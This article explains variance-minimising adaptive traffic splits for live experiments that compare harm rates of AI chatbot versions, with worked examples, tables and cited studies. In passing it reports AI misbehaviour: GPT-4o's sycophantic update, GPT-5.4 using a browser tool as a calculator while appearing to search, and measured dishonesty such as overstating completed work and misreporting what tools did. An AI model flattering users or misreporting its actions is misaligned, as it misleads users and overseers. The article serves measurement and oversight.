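# Variance-minimising adaptive traffic allocation for comparing the harm rates of AI model versions in live use

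## What is being compared and how traffic allocation affects it

Companies that offer AI chatbots replace the underlying language model every few months and adjust it more often. A developer can test a new version on prepared prompts before release, but how often it will harm people depends on how they use it in practice. The developer can estimate this with a live comparison, sending some incoming conversations to the new version and the rest to the version already in service (the baseline version) for some days or weeks, and counting how often each does harm. Software companies call this an A/B test, which in statistical terms is a randomised experiment with two arms.

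The developer has to choose how to divide traffic between the versions. An adaptive allocation rule changes the split as results come in. A variance-minimising rule does this to make the estimated difference in harm rates as precise as the number of conversations allows.

### Random assignment and the harm rate

If a developer switches every user to a new model at once instead of running an experiment, comparing harm rates from the week before and the week after mixes the model's effect with other causes of change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The rate for a given category of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also editing the system prompt (the model's standing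 instructions) during that time, so the variation cannot be attributed solely to changes in what users asked.

Random assignment avoids this problem. As each conversation arrives, software sends it to the new version with probability s, the traffic share, and otherwise to the baseline. Other events that week, such as a news story or a change to the system prompt, affect both groups at the same time. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the model version.

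The analyst then records each conversation as 1 if it was judged harmful and 0 if not. The harm rate is the share of conversations recorded as 1, written p0 for the baseline version and p1 for the new one. The two versions are compared using the harm-rate difference, p1 − p0, and the rate ratio, r = p1/p0.

In our running example, a baseline does harm in 10 conversations per 100,000 and a new version does harm in 20. The ratio of 2 shows how much worse the new version is, and the difference of 10 per 100,000 gives the number of additional harmful conversations, which would be 1,000 a day for a service with ten million conversations a day. These magnitudes are realistic. Williams and colleagues found that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 assistant turns, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9. Those figures count single replies,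 so they are not directly rates per conversation. The example assumes that conversations are independent, that both rates stay constant, that the judge makes no mistakes and that verdicts arrive at once, although real traffic violates all four assumptions to some degree.

### Why the split matters

Suppose one million conversations enter the experiment and half go to each version, a balanced split. On average, the new version will produce 100 harms and the baseline 50. In any one experiment, the new version's count could easily be 90 or 112, because chance affects which users turn up and what the model replies. For rare events, the typical deviation of a count is about its square root, so about 10 for the new version and 7 for the baseline. Both deviations affect the estimated difference between the versions. The variance of that estimate measures how widely it would scatter around the true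 value if the developer repeated the experiment many times.

The formula takes three steps. A single verdict of 1 or 0 has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n conversations divides that by n. And when the analyst subtracts one independent average from another, their variances add. With N conversations in all, sN go to the new version and (1 − s)N to the baseline, so the variance of the estimated difference is

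p1(1 − p1)/(sN) + p0(1 − p0)/((1 − s)N).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In the running example, the balanced split gives a standard error of 2.45 per 100,000, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about 4.8 either side of the estimate. This is enough to distinguish a true difference of 10 from zero. If the developer cautiously sends only 5% of the million conversations to the new version, the standard error rises to 6.4 and the interval extends about 12.6 either side, which is usually not enough.

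Raising s shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The sum is smallest when the two groups are in proportion to the standard deviations of their outcomes, a split that statisticians call the Neyman allocation:

s = σ1/(σ1 + σ0), where σ1 = √(p1(1 − p1)) and σ0 = √(p0(1 − p0)).

*On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* (2026) gives this form for yes/no outcomes. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) explains that the average of the more variable group is noisier and so gains more from extra observations. In *Adaptive Neyman Allocation*, Zhao (2023) gives an example from advertising on a social media site. Clicks under one strategy had about twice the standard deviation of clicks under the other, so the noisier strategy should get two thirds of the sample. Zhao also proves that when the experimenter knows nothing about the standard deviations, an even split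 gives the best worst-case result, which supports its common use as the default.

In the running example, the Neyman allocation sends 58.6% of the traffic to the new version, which lowers the variance by about 3% compared with the balanced split. The direction of the shift matters more here than its size. When a yes-or-no outcome happens less than half the time, the group with the higher rate also has the higher variance, so the most precise split sends most of the traffic to the version with the higher harm rate.

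### From survey strata to sequential experiments

The allocation comes from survey sampling. Neyman (1934) asked how to divide a fixed number of samples among the strata of a population, such as groups of similar districts. He showed that the number from each stratum should be proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. A Warsaw institute had made adjustments of this kind in a survey of the Polish working class, since some districts held many workers and others almost none. Two versions of a model correspond to two strata of equal size, though Neyman derived the rule for surveys, not experiments. As Neyman warned, an adjustment based on wrong guesses can leave the variance larger than no adjustment at all. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a dispute over who first obtained some of the basic results in sampling theory, but they credit the 1934 paper with turning the mathematics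 into plans for large-scale surveys.

Nobody knows the standard deviations before collecting data. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered drawing a preliminary sample of size m from each of two populations, estimating the ratio of their standard deviations, and dividing the remaining n − 2m observations accordingly. The problem is to choose m large enough to estimate the ratio well but small enough to leave enough observations to benefit from the estimate. Robbins also posed a version in which the experimenter uses all the data so far to choose which population to sample next, but he solved neither problem.

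*Sigmoid-FTRL* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a revival of interest in adaptive experiments over the past twenty years. Much of the early work aimed to estimate the best traffic split, but a good estimate does not guarantee that the final comparison has the lowest possible variance. More recently, Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *CLIP-OGD*, and Kato and colleagues independently proposed a measure that addresses this gap, called Neyman regret.

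Neyman regret works like a running bill. Let y(1) and y(0) be the outcomes that a conversation would have under the new version and under the baseline. If the rule assigns the conversation to the new version with probability p, the charge is

y(1)²/p + y(0)²/(1 − p).

Dai and colleagues use an inverse-probability-weighted estimator, which divides each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it. With yes/no harms, only conversations in which at least one version would do harm add to the estimator's variance, and they add more the less likely the rule was to send them to that version. Neyman regret is the sum of these contributions under the rule minus the sum under the best fixed split, chosen in hindsight. If it grows more slowly than the number of conversations, the rule's variance approaches that of the Neyman allocation. Dai and colleagues proved that a rule with this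 property exists, under conditions on the outcomes that are harder to meet when harms are rare. Zhao studied experiments that change the split only a few times, and Chen and colleagues have since extended the theory to estimators that use background information about each subject.

### Three aims that pull apart

A developer running a live harm comparison wants a precise estimate, but also wants few users to be harmed during the experiment. If the new version is worse, each conversation it handles carries an expected p1 − p0 excess harms, meaning harms beyond those the baseline would have caused in the same conversation. A developer may therefore set an exposure limit, which caps the share or number of conversations the new version handles, or a harm budget, which is the number of excess harms the experiment may risk. If the new version is dangerous, the developer also wants to know long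 before the estimate is precise.

For the running example, the table shows how the choice of split affects each aim. All columns except the last assume one million conversations.

| Share to the new version | Expected harms under the new version | Standard error, per 100,000 | Expected excess harms | Total conversations before the new version's expected harms reach ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 10.05 | 2 | 2,500,000 |
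| 5% | 10 | 6.41 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 2.45 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 58.6% (Neyman allocation) | 117 | 2.41 | 59 | 85,000 |

Sending a small share of traffic to the new version protects users, but the developer takes longer to learn about its harms. In this example, a large share improves both precision and early warning. The two goals still differ, because early warning depends on harms showing up soon under the new version, whereas precision at the end also depends on how well the experiment has measured the baseline.

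Early warning creates a statistical problem, which Robbins described in the same paper. An experimenter who keeps checking the data and stops the first time an ordinary test crosses its threshold is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A developer who watches a dashboard for signs of harm has the same problem. An anytime-valid test solves it by keeping the false-alarm rate within its set limit, however often anyone checks the data and whenever the experiment ends. Research on allocation has mostly assumed experiments of fixed length, although *Confidence Horizons* (2026) considers Neyman allocation in an experiment that may stop early.

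### Why a bandit algorithm is the wrong tool for precision

Many engineers will associate adaptive traffic allocation with bandit algorithms, which websites use to send more visitors to the better of several pages or adverts. Robbins also describes this problem. A player has two coins of unknown bias, earns a dollar for every head, and must choose which coin to toss next. Robbins says explicitly that the task does not include estimating the gap between the coins. His example rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this rule earns at most about 17 cents a toss less than always using the better coin, while a player who ignores the results can earn as much as 50 cents less.

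If a harmless conversation counts as a head in the running example, the baseline runs for 10,000 conversations on average before a harm triggers a switch, and the new version runs for 5,000. Under this rule, the new version therefore ends up with a third of the traffic. The Neyman allocation would give it 58.6%, so the two approaches move traffic in opposite directions from an even split.

More refined bandit algorithms drive the worse arm's share of traffic towards zero. Their performance is measured by outcome regret, the shortfall against using the better arm throughout. When the new version is the worse one, this is the number of excess harms. Dai and colleagues proved that low outcome regret and low Neyman regret are in general incompatible. If an algorithm guarantees outcome regret that grows no faster than T^q over T subjects, with q below 1, then for some sequences of outcomes its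 Neyman regret grows at least as fast as T^(2−q), and so faster than T itself. This happens because an algorithm that has nearly stopped using one arm collects too little data to measure it well. If a bandit algorithm stopped using the new version after 20,000 of the million conversations, the standard error of the estimated difference would be 10 per 100,000, as large as the difference itself.

The formal proof assumes that the treatment changes every subject's outcome by the same amount. Yes/no harms cannot satisfy this, because the new version would have to do harm in every conversation and the baseline in none. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the conflict holds under weaker conditions. For harm rates, the variance formula already shows the conflict, because its first term grows without bound as s goes to zero.

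Choosing between these aims is partly an ethical question, which Dai and colleagues discuss in an appendix. They suggest that a variance-minimising design may be more ethical because researchers can learn what is harmful while exposing fewer people to the experimental treatment, though they don't recommend it in every case. When harms are rare and the new version is worse, however, this design sends more conversations to the new version than a balanced experiment with the same precision. To match a balanced experiment with a million conversations, the Neyman allocation needs only about 971,000, but it sends 569,000 of them to the new version instead of 500,000. This raises the expected excess harms from 50 to 57.

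### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes live A/B tests on a small number of users as a routine step before a model update. OpenAI ran these tests on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update looked good on the measures tracked, which were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI released it, began to withdraw it days later, and conceded that the tests had lacked the right signals for sycophancy. Because the tests did not measure this harm, no split of traffic between the versions would have helped.

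Published work that does count harms relies mainly on replay. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, had the candidate model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to label the result. After release, they applied the same grader to real traffic. No user sees the trial replies, which is a great advantage over a live split. When the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Individual forecasts could still be very inaccurate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search, and the forecast rate for this deceptive behaviour was 1.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI reports estimates from the same replay method in its system card for GPT-5.5, and says in the card for GPT-5.6 that it continues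 to monitor harm categories after launch.

Replay followed by monitoring compares one period with another, so it lacks the protection of simultaneous random assignment. A web search centred on OpenAI and a search of preprints found no developer that has publicly reported using an adaptive allocation rule to compare harm rates in live traffic. Developers have no duty to publish how they split their traffic, so some may use such rules privately.

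## Defining the harm, the unit of assignment and the starting estimates

An adaptive allocation rule uses one outcome per conversation, coded 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Before the comparison starts, the developer has to decide what counts as harm, whether to randomise users or conversations, and what harm rates to expect. The rule cannot correct a poor definition of harm, because it estimates the difference between versions in whatever outcome is recorded, even one that has little to do with harm.

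### Which behaviours count

The developer needs a written definition of harm that different readers would apply in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides that set out which replies the company does and doesn't want from its model in such conversations. Even experts disagree about these cases. Clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

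A developer also has to decide whether to pool different behaviours. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 in GPT-5.4's live traffic. Assuming no reply fell into more than one category, the rates add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 replies. Nearly three quarters of that comes from four kinds of dishonesty: fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, overstating completed work and misreporting what tools did. Unsafe help with self-harm contributes 3.7 per 100,000. If that rate doubled, the pooled rate would rise by about 0.3%, which is too small to notice, so a developer who cares about self-harm has to count it separately.

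Severity weights are a compromise, but they reduce precision. Suppose one in ten of the running example's harms is severe, and the developer counts each severe harm as 10 and every other harm as 1. Under the new version, 18 ordinary and 2 severe harms per 100,000 conversations give a weighted rate of 38 instead of 20. The variance depends on the squares of the weights, so it rises from 20 to 18 + 2 × 100 = 218. For the same relative precision, the developer needs about three times as many conversations (218/38² compared with 20/20²), because the result now depends mainly on the few severe cases.

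Any list will also be incomplete. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use, and proposes looking for them in users' reactions. Williams and colleagues ran an open-ended search on about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. They assumed that their procedure would catch any type that occurred at least ten times, so the search could rule out only types that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

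### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollout

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test because the test's measures rewarded sycophancy. OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used this kind of rating as a measure, so it partly checked whether training had achieved its aim. A user who enjoys flattery may give a thumbs-up and come back the next day, so a more harmful model can score better on these measures.

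Some expert testers also said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and launched the model because users had reacted well to it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns. The company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

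The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode.

To measure the harm, OpenAI would have needed a judge to check the replies for flattery, or for encouragement of anger and impulsive decisions. Users' own reports would not have been enough. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes emails OpenAI's leaders received that March, a month before the update, from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. People that enthusiastic would probably have rated it highly. OpenAI has since committed to letting proxy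 measurements or qualitative signals block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

### Assigning users instead of conversations

The running example so far assigns each conversation separately, but a developer should usually assign users instead and keep each of them on the same version throughout the experiment. Chatbots can carry memories from one conversation to the next, and according to OpenAI's account of the rollout, memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has also described signs of self-harm risk that are spread across messages and become clear only over time. If a user alternates between versions, one version may foster a dependence that leads to a harmful conversation with the other version days later. The analyst would then count the harm against the wrong version.

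The unit of assignment also limits what the developer can measure. It cannot be finer than the unit of analysis, since a single unit of analysis would then contain both treatments (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018, *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*). A developer who wants to know the share of users harmed therefore has to assign users. That share can differ greatly from the share of messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

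Sometimes users are the wrong unit too. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that people under one enterprise contract must have the same features, so the experimenter has to assign the whole account to one version. A service that cannot recognise returning visitors may have to assign each request separately.

Assigning users makes the estimate less precise, because one person's conversations resemble each other. If every user has m conversations, Deng and colleagues' formula multiplies the variance by

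1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Here ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between users. For rare harms, it is close to the chance that a second conversation by the same user is harmful, given that the first one was.

Suppose the million conversations in the running example come from 50,000 users with 20 conversations each, and only one user in 1,000 is at risk. These at-risk users suffer harm in 10% of their conversations under the baseline and 20% under the new version. The overall rates are still 10 and 20 per 100,000, but ρ is now about 0.1 for the baseline and 0.2 for the new version, so the design effects are 2.9 and 4.8. With a balanced split, the standard error rises from 2.45 to 5.0 per 100,000, and an interval around the true difference of 10 barely excludes zero. The expected 100 harms under the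 new version come from about 25 users, and chance could easily have put 20 or 30 at-risk users in that group.

The 10% and 20% are invented, but a risk can realistically be concentrated in so few people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Concentration also changes the best split. In this example, the new version's share of traffic under the Neyman allocation rises from 58.6% to about 65% when the allocation is calculated from the variation between users.

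Real users differ in how much they use a chatbot, so the simple formula does not apply exactly. Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method, which treats the harm rate as average harms per user divided by average conversations per user, and calculates its variance from each user's totals. They tested it on simulated data with 1,000 clusters of very different sizes. The true standard error was 0.0090. An analysis that ignored the clusters gave 0.0052, understating the variance by a factor of nearly three, while the delta method gave 0.0091. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) applies the method to planning how many users an experiment needs.

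Keeping users on one version also slows down an adaptive rule, because a new traffic share applies only to users who have not yet arrived. If 60% of users have already arrived when the rule raises the new version's share from 5% to 50%, that version ends up with only 23% of users (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%). In an emergency, the developer can still move everyone back to the baseline at once. The running example still treats conversations as independent to keep the arithmetic simple, but in a real experiment the developer would have to multiply its sample sizes by the design effect.

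### How classifier errors hide a difference

Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers rely on classifiers. These are often language models whose prompt contains the written definition of the harm. Two numbers describe such a classifier. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is p, the share of all conversations flagged is

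q = Se × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. In the running example, the flag rates are then

- baseline: 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.00109, or 109 per 100,000
- new version: 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.9998 = 0.00118, or 118 per 100,000.

The new version does twice as much harm, but its flag rate is only 1.08 times as high, because about 100 of the flags in each group are false and these far outnumber the flags for real harms.

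The sample needed to detect a difference is proportional to the sum of the two variances divided by the square of the difference. For rare events, the variance nearly equals the rate. With rates expressed per 100,000 conversations, this ratio is (20 + 10)/10² = 0.30 with perfect verdicts and (118 + 109)/9² = 2.80 with the classifier, so using the classifier requires more than nine times as many conversations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a balanced experiment needs about 470,000 conversations with perfect verdicts and 4.4 million with this classifier.

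The table repeats the calculation for other classifiers.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Apparent ratio | Conversations needed, as a multiple of the number with perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.47 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.08 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 | 7.7 |
| 45% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.2 |

False positives are a bigger problem than missed harms. A classifier that misses more than half of all harms but never raises a false alarm is far more useful here than one that catches every harm and wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from work at Pinterest, where the team measures how often users see content that breaks the site's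 rules. When 1 view in 1,000 is a violation, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about half of the detections false. The team therefore tunes its LLM labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Its experts usually find that the false positives are borderline material, so even an inflated figure reflects content that is unpleasant for users.

False positives also remove most of the benefit of an unequal split. They make the two flag rates nearly equal, so the Neyman allocation for flags sends 51% of traffic to the new version. This lowers the variance by 0.04% compared with a balanced split, whereas the reduction with perfect verdicts was 3%.

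One remedy is to have people check the flags. A balanced experiment with a million conversations would produce about 1,135 flags, which a small team could read. If the team removed every false positive, the sample needed would fall to 1.1 times the ideal. Reviewers make mistakes too, as the clinicians' disagreements suggest. Their verdicts also arrive later than the classifier's, which makes it harder to adapt the allocation.

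Reviewing flags cannot find the harms that the classifier missed, and the classifier's sensitivity may be well below 90%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge checking agents that carry out transactions for customers. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it reported no failures, and the paper warns that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. If the classifier catches only 20% of harms and its false-positive rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the running example's ratio of 2 appears as 1.02, and the experiment needs about 170 times as many conversations.

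If the developer knows both error rates, a standard correction recovers the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the notation used here, it is

p = (q − f)/(Se − f).

For the baseline, (108.99 − 100)/0.899 gives the correct rate of 10 per 100,000. The correction removes the bias but not the noise. With a million conversations split evenly, the standard error of the corrected difference is 7.5 per 100,000, compared with 2.45 if every verdict were correct.

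The correction can also be badly wrong if the classifier's error rates differ between the two versions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions with known answers, where one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. When an LLM judge graded the answers and Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, the better model appeared 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. This happened because the judge was much better at grading one model than the other. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model.

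When harms are rare, a tiny difference between the versions' false-positive rates can reverse the comparison. If the false-positive rate is 1.0 per 1,000 for the baseline but 0.9 for the new version, the flag rates become 109 and 108 per 100,000, and the more harmful version looks slightly safer. A change in writing style might well cause a difference of that size. Measuring one version's false-positive rate with a standard error of 2 per 100,000 would require labelling about 2.5 million randomly chosen harmless conversations. Checking the flagged conversations from each version takes much less labelling, but estimating sensitivity still requires labels for some unflagged ones, and choosing which conversations to label is a separate allocation problem.

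### Starting estimates from replayed conversations

The developer needs rough values of p0 and p1 to decide how long the experiment should run, how to split traffic at first and where to set an exposure limit. It can estimate the baseline's rate from that version's recent traffic. For the new version, the most detailed published method is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the replay approach of Williams and colleagues.

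The new version writes the next reply to each of a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, and a grader based on GPT-5 labels the replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 behaviours on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

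OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced the method and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors can be roughly ten times the median, and the calculator forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The running example's rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 conversations, are well above that limit.

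A developer could also assume that the new version will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, this assumption did about as well as replay overall. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour had changed, coming closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most in a safety comparison, so the replay forecasts are still worth having.

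A typical error in the forecast for p1 hardly matters for the traffic split. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the variance is about 1% higher than under the best split. A tenfold error raises it by 36%, which is considerably worse than a balanced split and confirms Neyman's warning about wrong guesses. The same error is more serious for the exposure limit. A developer who allows the new version 50,000 conversations, expecting 10 harms, would see about 100 if the true rate were ten times the forecast.

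The forecasts also describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The study excluded business customers, programmers using the API, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A harm concentrated in any of these groups could have a very different rate from the forecast.

Outsiders can make rougher estimates from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their estimates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within about a factor of 3 of the real rates on average. The estimates were much less accurate for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in the older conversations.

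### What a live comparison adds

Replay keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed, but people using a new model may ask it for different things, respond differently to its answers and come to rely on it more or less. Williams and colleagues measured part of this effect by having GPT-5.4 continue two sets of conversations, one from users of GPT-5.2 and one from users of GPT-5.4. They concluded that if the replay software had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst errors in the actual forecasts were much larger, and they traced most of these to differences between the replay software and the live service. Even so, an error of 2.5 times is larger than the doubling that the comparison in the running example is meant to detect.

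The two sets of conversations also came from different months, so the comparison mixes users' reactions to the new model with whatever else changed between winter and spring. A live experiment avoids this because both versions serve users at the same time. It also covers parts of the service that a simulation leaves out. Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulated customers to screen new versions of its service agents, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that this caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. However, the simulated tools return invented responses, so the simulation does not test delays, stored data or side effects, and the bank bases its release decisions on live results.

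Users' reactions may matter especially for harms such as emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage it in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 32.1. Dependence can build up over many exchanges, whereas the replay produced only one reply at a time. That may explain some of the gap, although in preliminary tests the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. A live experiment that keeps people on the same version for several weeks could measure this build-up directly.

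## How much precision an unequal split can gain when harms are rare

A developer with rough values for p0 and p1 can calculate before the experiment how much an unequal split would save. For rare yes/no harms, the relative saving depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two rates, and it is at most 3% when the higher rate is no more than double the lower.

### The saving at each rate ratio

The variance of the estimated difference, σ1²/(sN) + σ0²/((1 − s)N), is smallest where its derivative with respect to s is zero, which means

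σ1²/s² = σ0²/(1 − s)².

Taking square roots gives s/(1 − s) = σ1/σ0, which is the Neyman allocation. The variance is then (σ1 + σ0)²/N, compared with 2(σ1² + σ0²)/N for a balanced split.

When harms are rare, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so σ = √(p(1 − p)) is practically √p. The new version's share becomes √p1/(√p0 + √p1), and dividing the two variances gives

variance relative to a balanced split = (1 + √r)²/(2(1 + r)).

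When harms are rare, the best split and the percentage saving depend only on the ratio of the two harm rates. Both are the same for a rise from 1 to 2 harms per 100,000 as for a rise from 10 to 20.

| Rate ratio r | Share to the new version | Variance relative to a balanced split | Extra excess harms, at the same precision as a balanced split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 55% | 0.99 | 9% |
| 2 | 59% | 0.97 | 14% |
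| 4 | 67% | 0.90 | 20% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.79 | 20% |
| 100 | 91% | 0.60 | 9% |

The best split reduces the variance only slightly compared with a balanced one, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. If s* is the best share, using s instead raises the variance by the fraction (s − s*)²/(s(1 − s)). In the running example, a balanced split is 8.6 percentage points from the best share, which raises the variance by 2.9%. Any share between 48% and 68% keeps the variance within 5% of the minimum, but a cautious 5% share raises it to seven times the minimum.

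*How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) gives the same penalty in terms of standard deviations. A balanced trial needs 4% more patients than the Neyman allocation when one standard deviation is 1.5 times the other, 11% more when it is twice as large and 25% more when it is three times as large. The penalty never exceeds 100%. For rare harms, these ratios of standard deviations correspond to rate ratios of 2.25, 4 and 9. An experimenter who can extend the trial can recover all the lost power by increasing the sample by the same percentage, and a service with millions of conversations a day can do this easily.

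The best split can be close to even, as it was in RECOVERY, a large trial of COVID-19 treatments. In that trial, 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone died, compared with 25.7% given standard care. Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022), in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*, calculated that the Neyman allocation for these rates was 51% to 49%.

All these figures assume the developer already knows p0 and p1. As *When and How to Pilot* points out, the Neyman variance limits how much any rule based on a pilot can gain over a balanced split. A rule that estimates the rates from its own traffic will usually gain less.

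### More traffic to the more harmful version

Clinical trials face the same conflict between precision and safety, which trial statisticians usually describe in terms of successes. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) note that the Neyman allocation gives more patients the worse treatment when the two treatments' success rates add up to more than 1. In the running example, 99.99% of the baseline's conversations and 99.98% of the new version's are harmless. These rates add up to almost 2, as they will in any comparison of rare harms.

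When successes are rare, the Neyman allocation, which maximises precision, also gives more patients the better treatment. In *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?*, Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025) simulate a cancer trial in which 30% of patients respond to the new drug and 5% to a placebo, and the Neyman allocation gives about two thirds of the patients the new drug. For trials where the Neyman allocation favours the worse treatment, Rosenberger and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2001 that minimises the number of failures at a given precision.

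The last column of the table shows how much harm the Neyman allocation adds. It causes (r + √r)/(r + 1) times as many excess harms as a balanced experiment with the same precision, and the increase peaks at 21% when r is about 6. If the new version is safer, the baseline gets the larger share of traffic, such as 59% at r = 0.5.

The direction of the shift also depends on which comparison the developer wants to make. The Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the harm-rate difference. A developer who wants to say how many times more harmful the new version is needs a precise rate ratio, which analysts usually estimate on a logarithmic scale. For rare harms, the variance of the log ratio is approximately

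1/(sNp1) + 1/((1 − s)Np0),

or one over the expected harms in each group, added together. The baseline produces fewer harms per conversation, so it now needs more traffic. The best share for the new version is √p0/(√p0 + √p1), which is 41% in the running example. The 59% that is best for the difference makes the variance of the log ratio 9% higher than a balanced split does. A balanced split is within 3% of the best for both measures, which is a practical reason to choose it if the developer intends to report both.

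### Sample sizes for the running example

Suppose the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting the doubling from 10 to 20 harms per 100,000 and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test is one-sided because only an increase in harm would block the release. The usual formula for the number of conversations is

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (p1/s + p0/(1 − s))/(p1 − p0)²,

where 1.645 is the normal-distribution multiplier for a 5% one-sided error and 1.282 is the one for 90% power.

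A balanced split needs about 514,000 conversations, 257,000 of them on the new version. The Neyman allocation needs about 499,000, with 292,000 on the new version. Expected excess harms rise by about 14%, from 25.7 to 29.2. In return, the developer saves 15,000 conversations, which is about two minutes' traffic for a service that handles ten million a day.

The saving is proportionally larger at r = 10, where the total falls from about 23,000 conversations to 18,000, but a tenfold difference in harm rates is easy to detect with any reasonable split. The formula also becomes unreliable, because the baseline would handle only 4,400 conversations and produce 0.44 harms on average. In nearly two thirds of experiments it would produce none. The estimated baseline variance would then be zero, and the analysis would treat the baseline's harm rate as exactly known.

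### Why the lowest variance does not give the highest power

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2019) show in *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* that, for yes/no outcomes, a balanced split is either the best for power or usually close to it. Power is a test's chance of detecting a real difference. They dispute the assumption, made by many statisticians, that the split with the lowest variance also gives the highest power.

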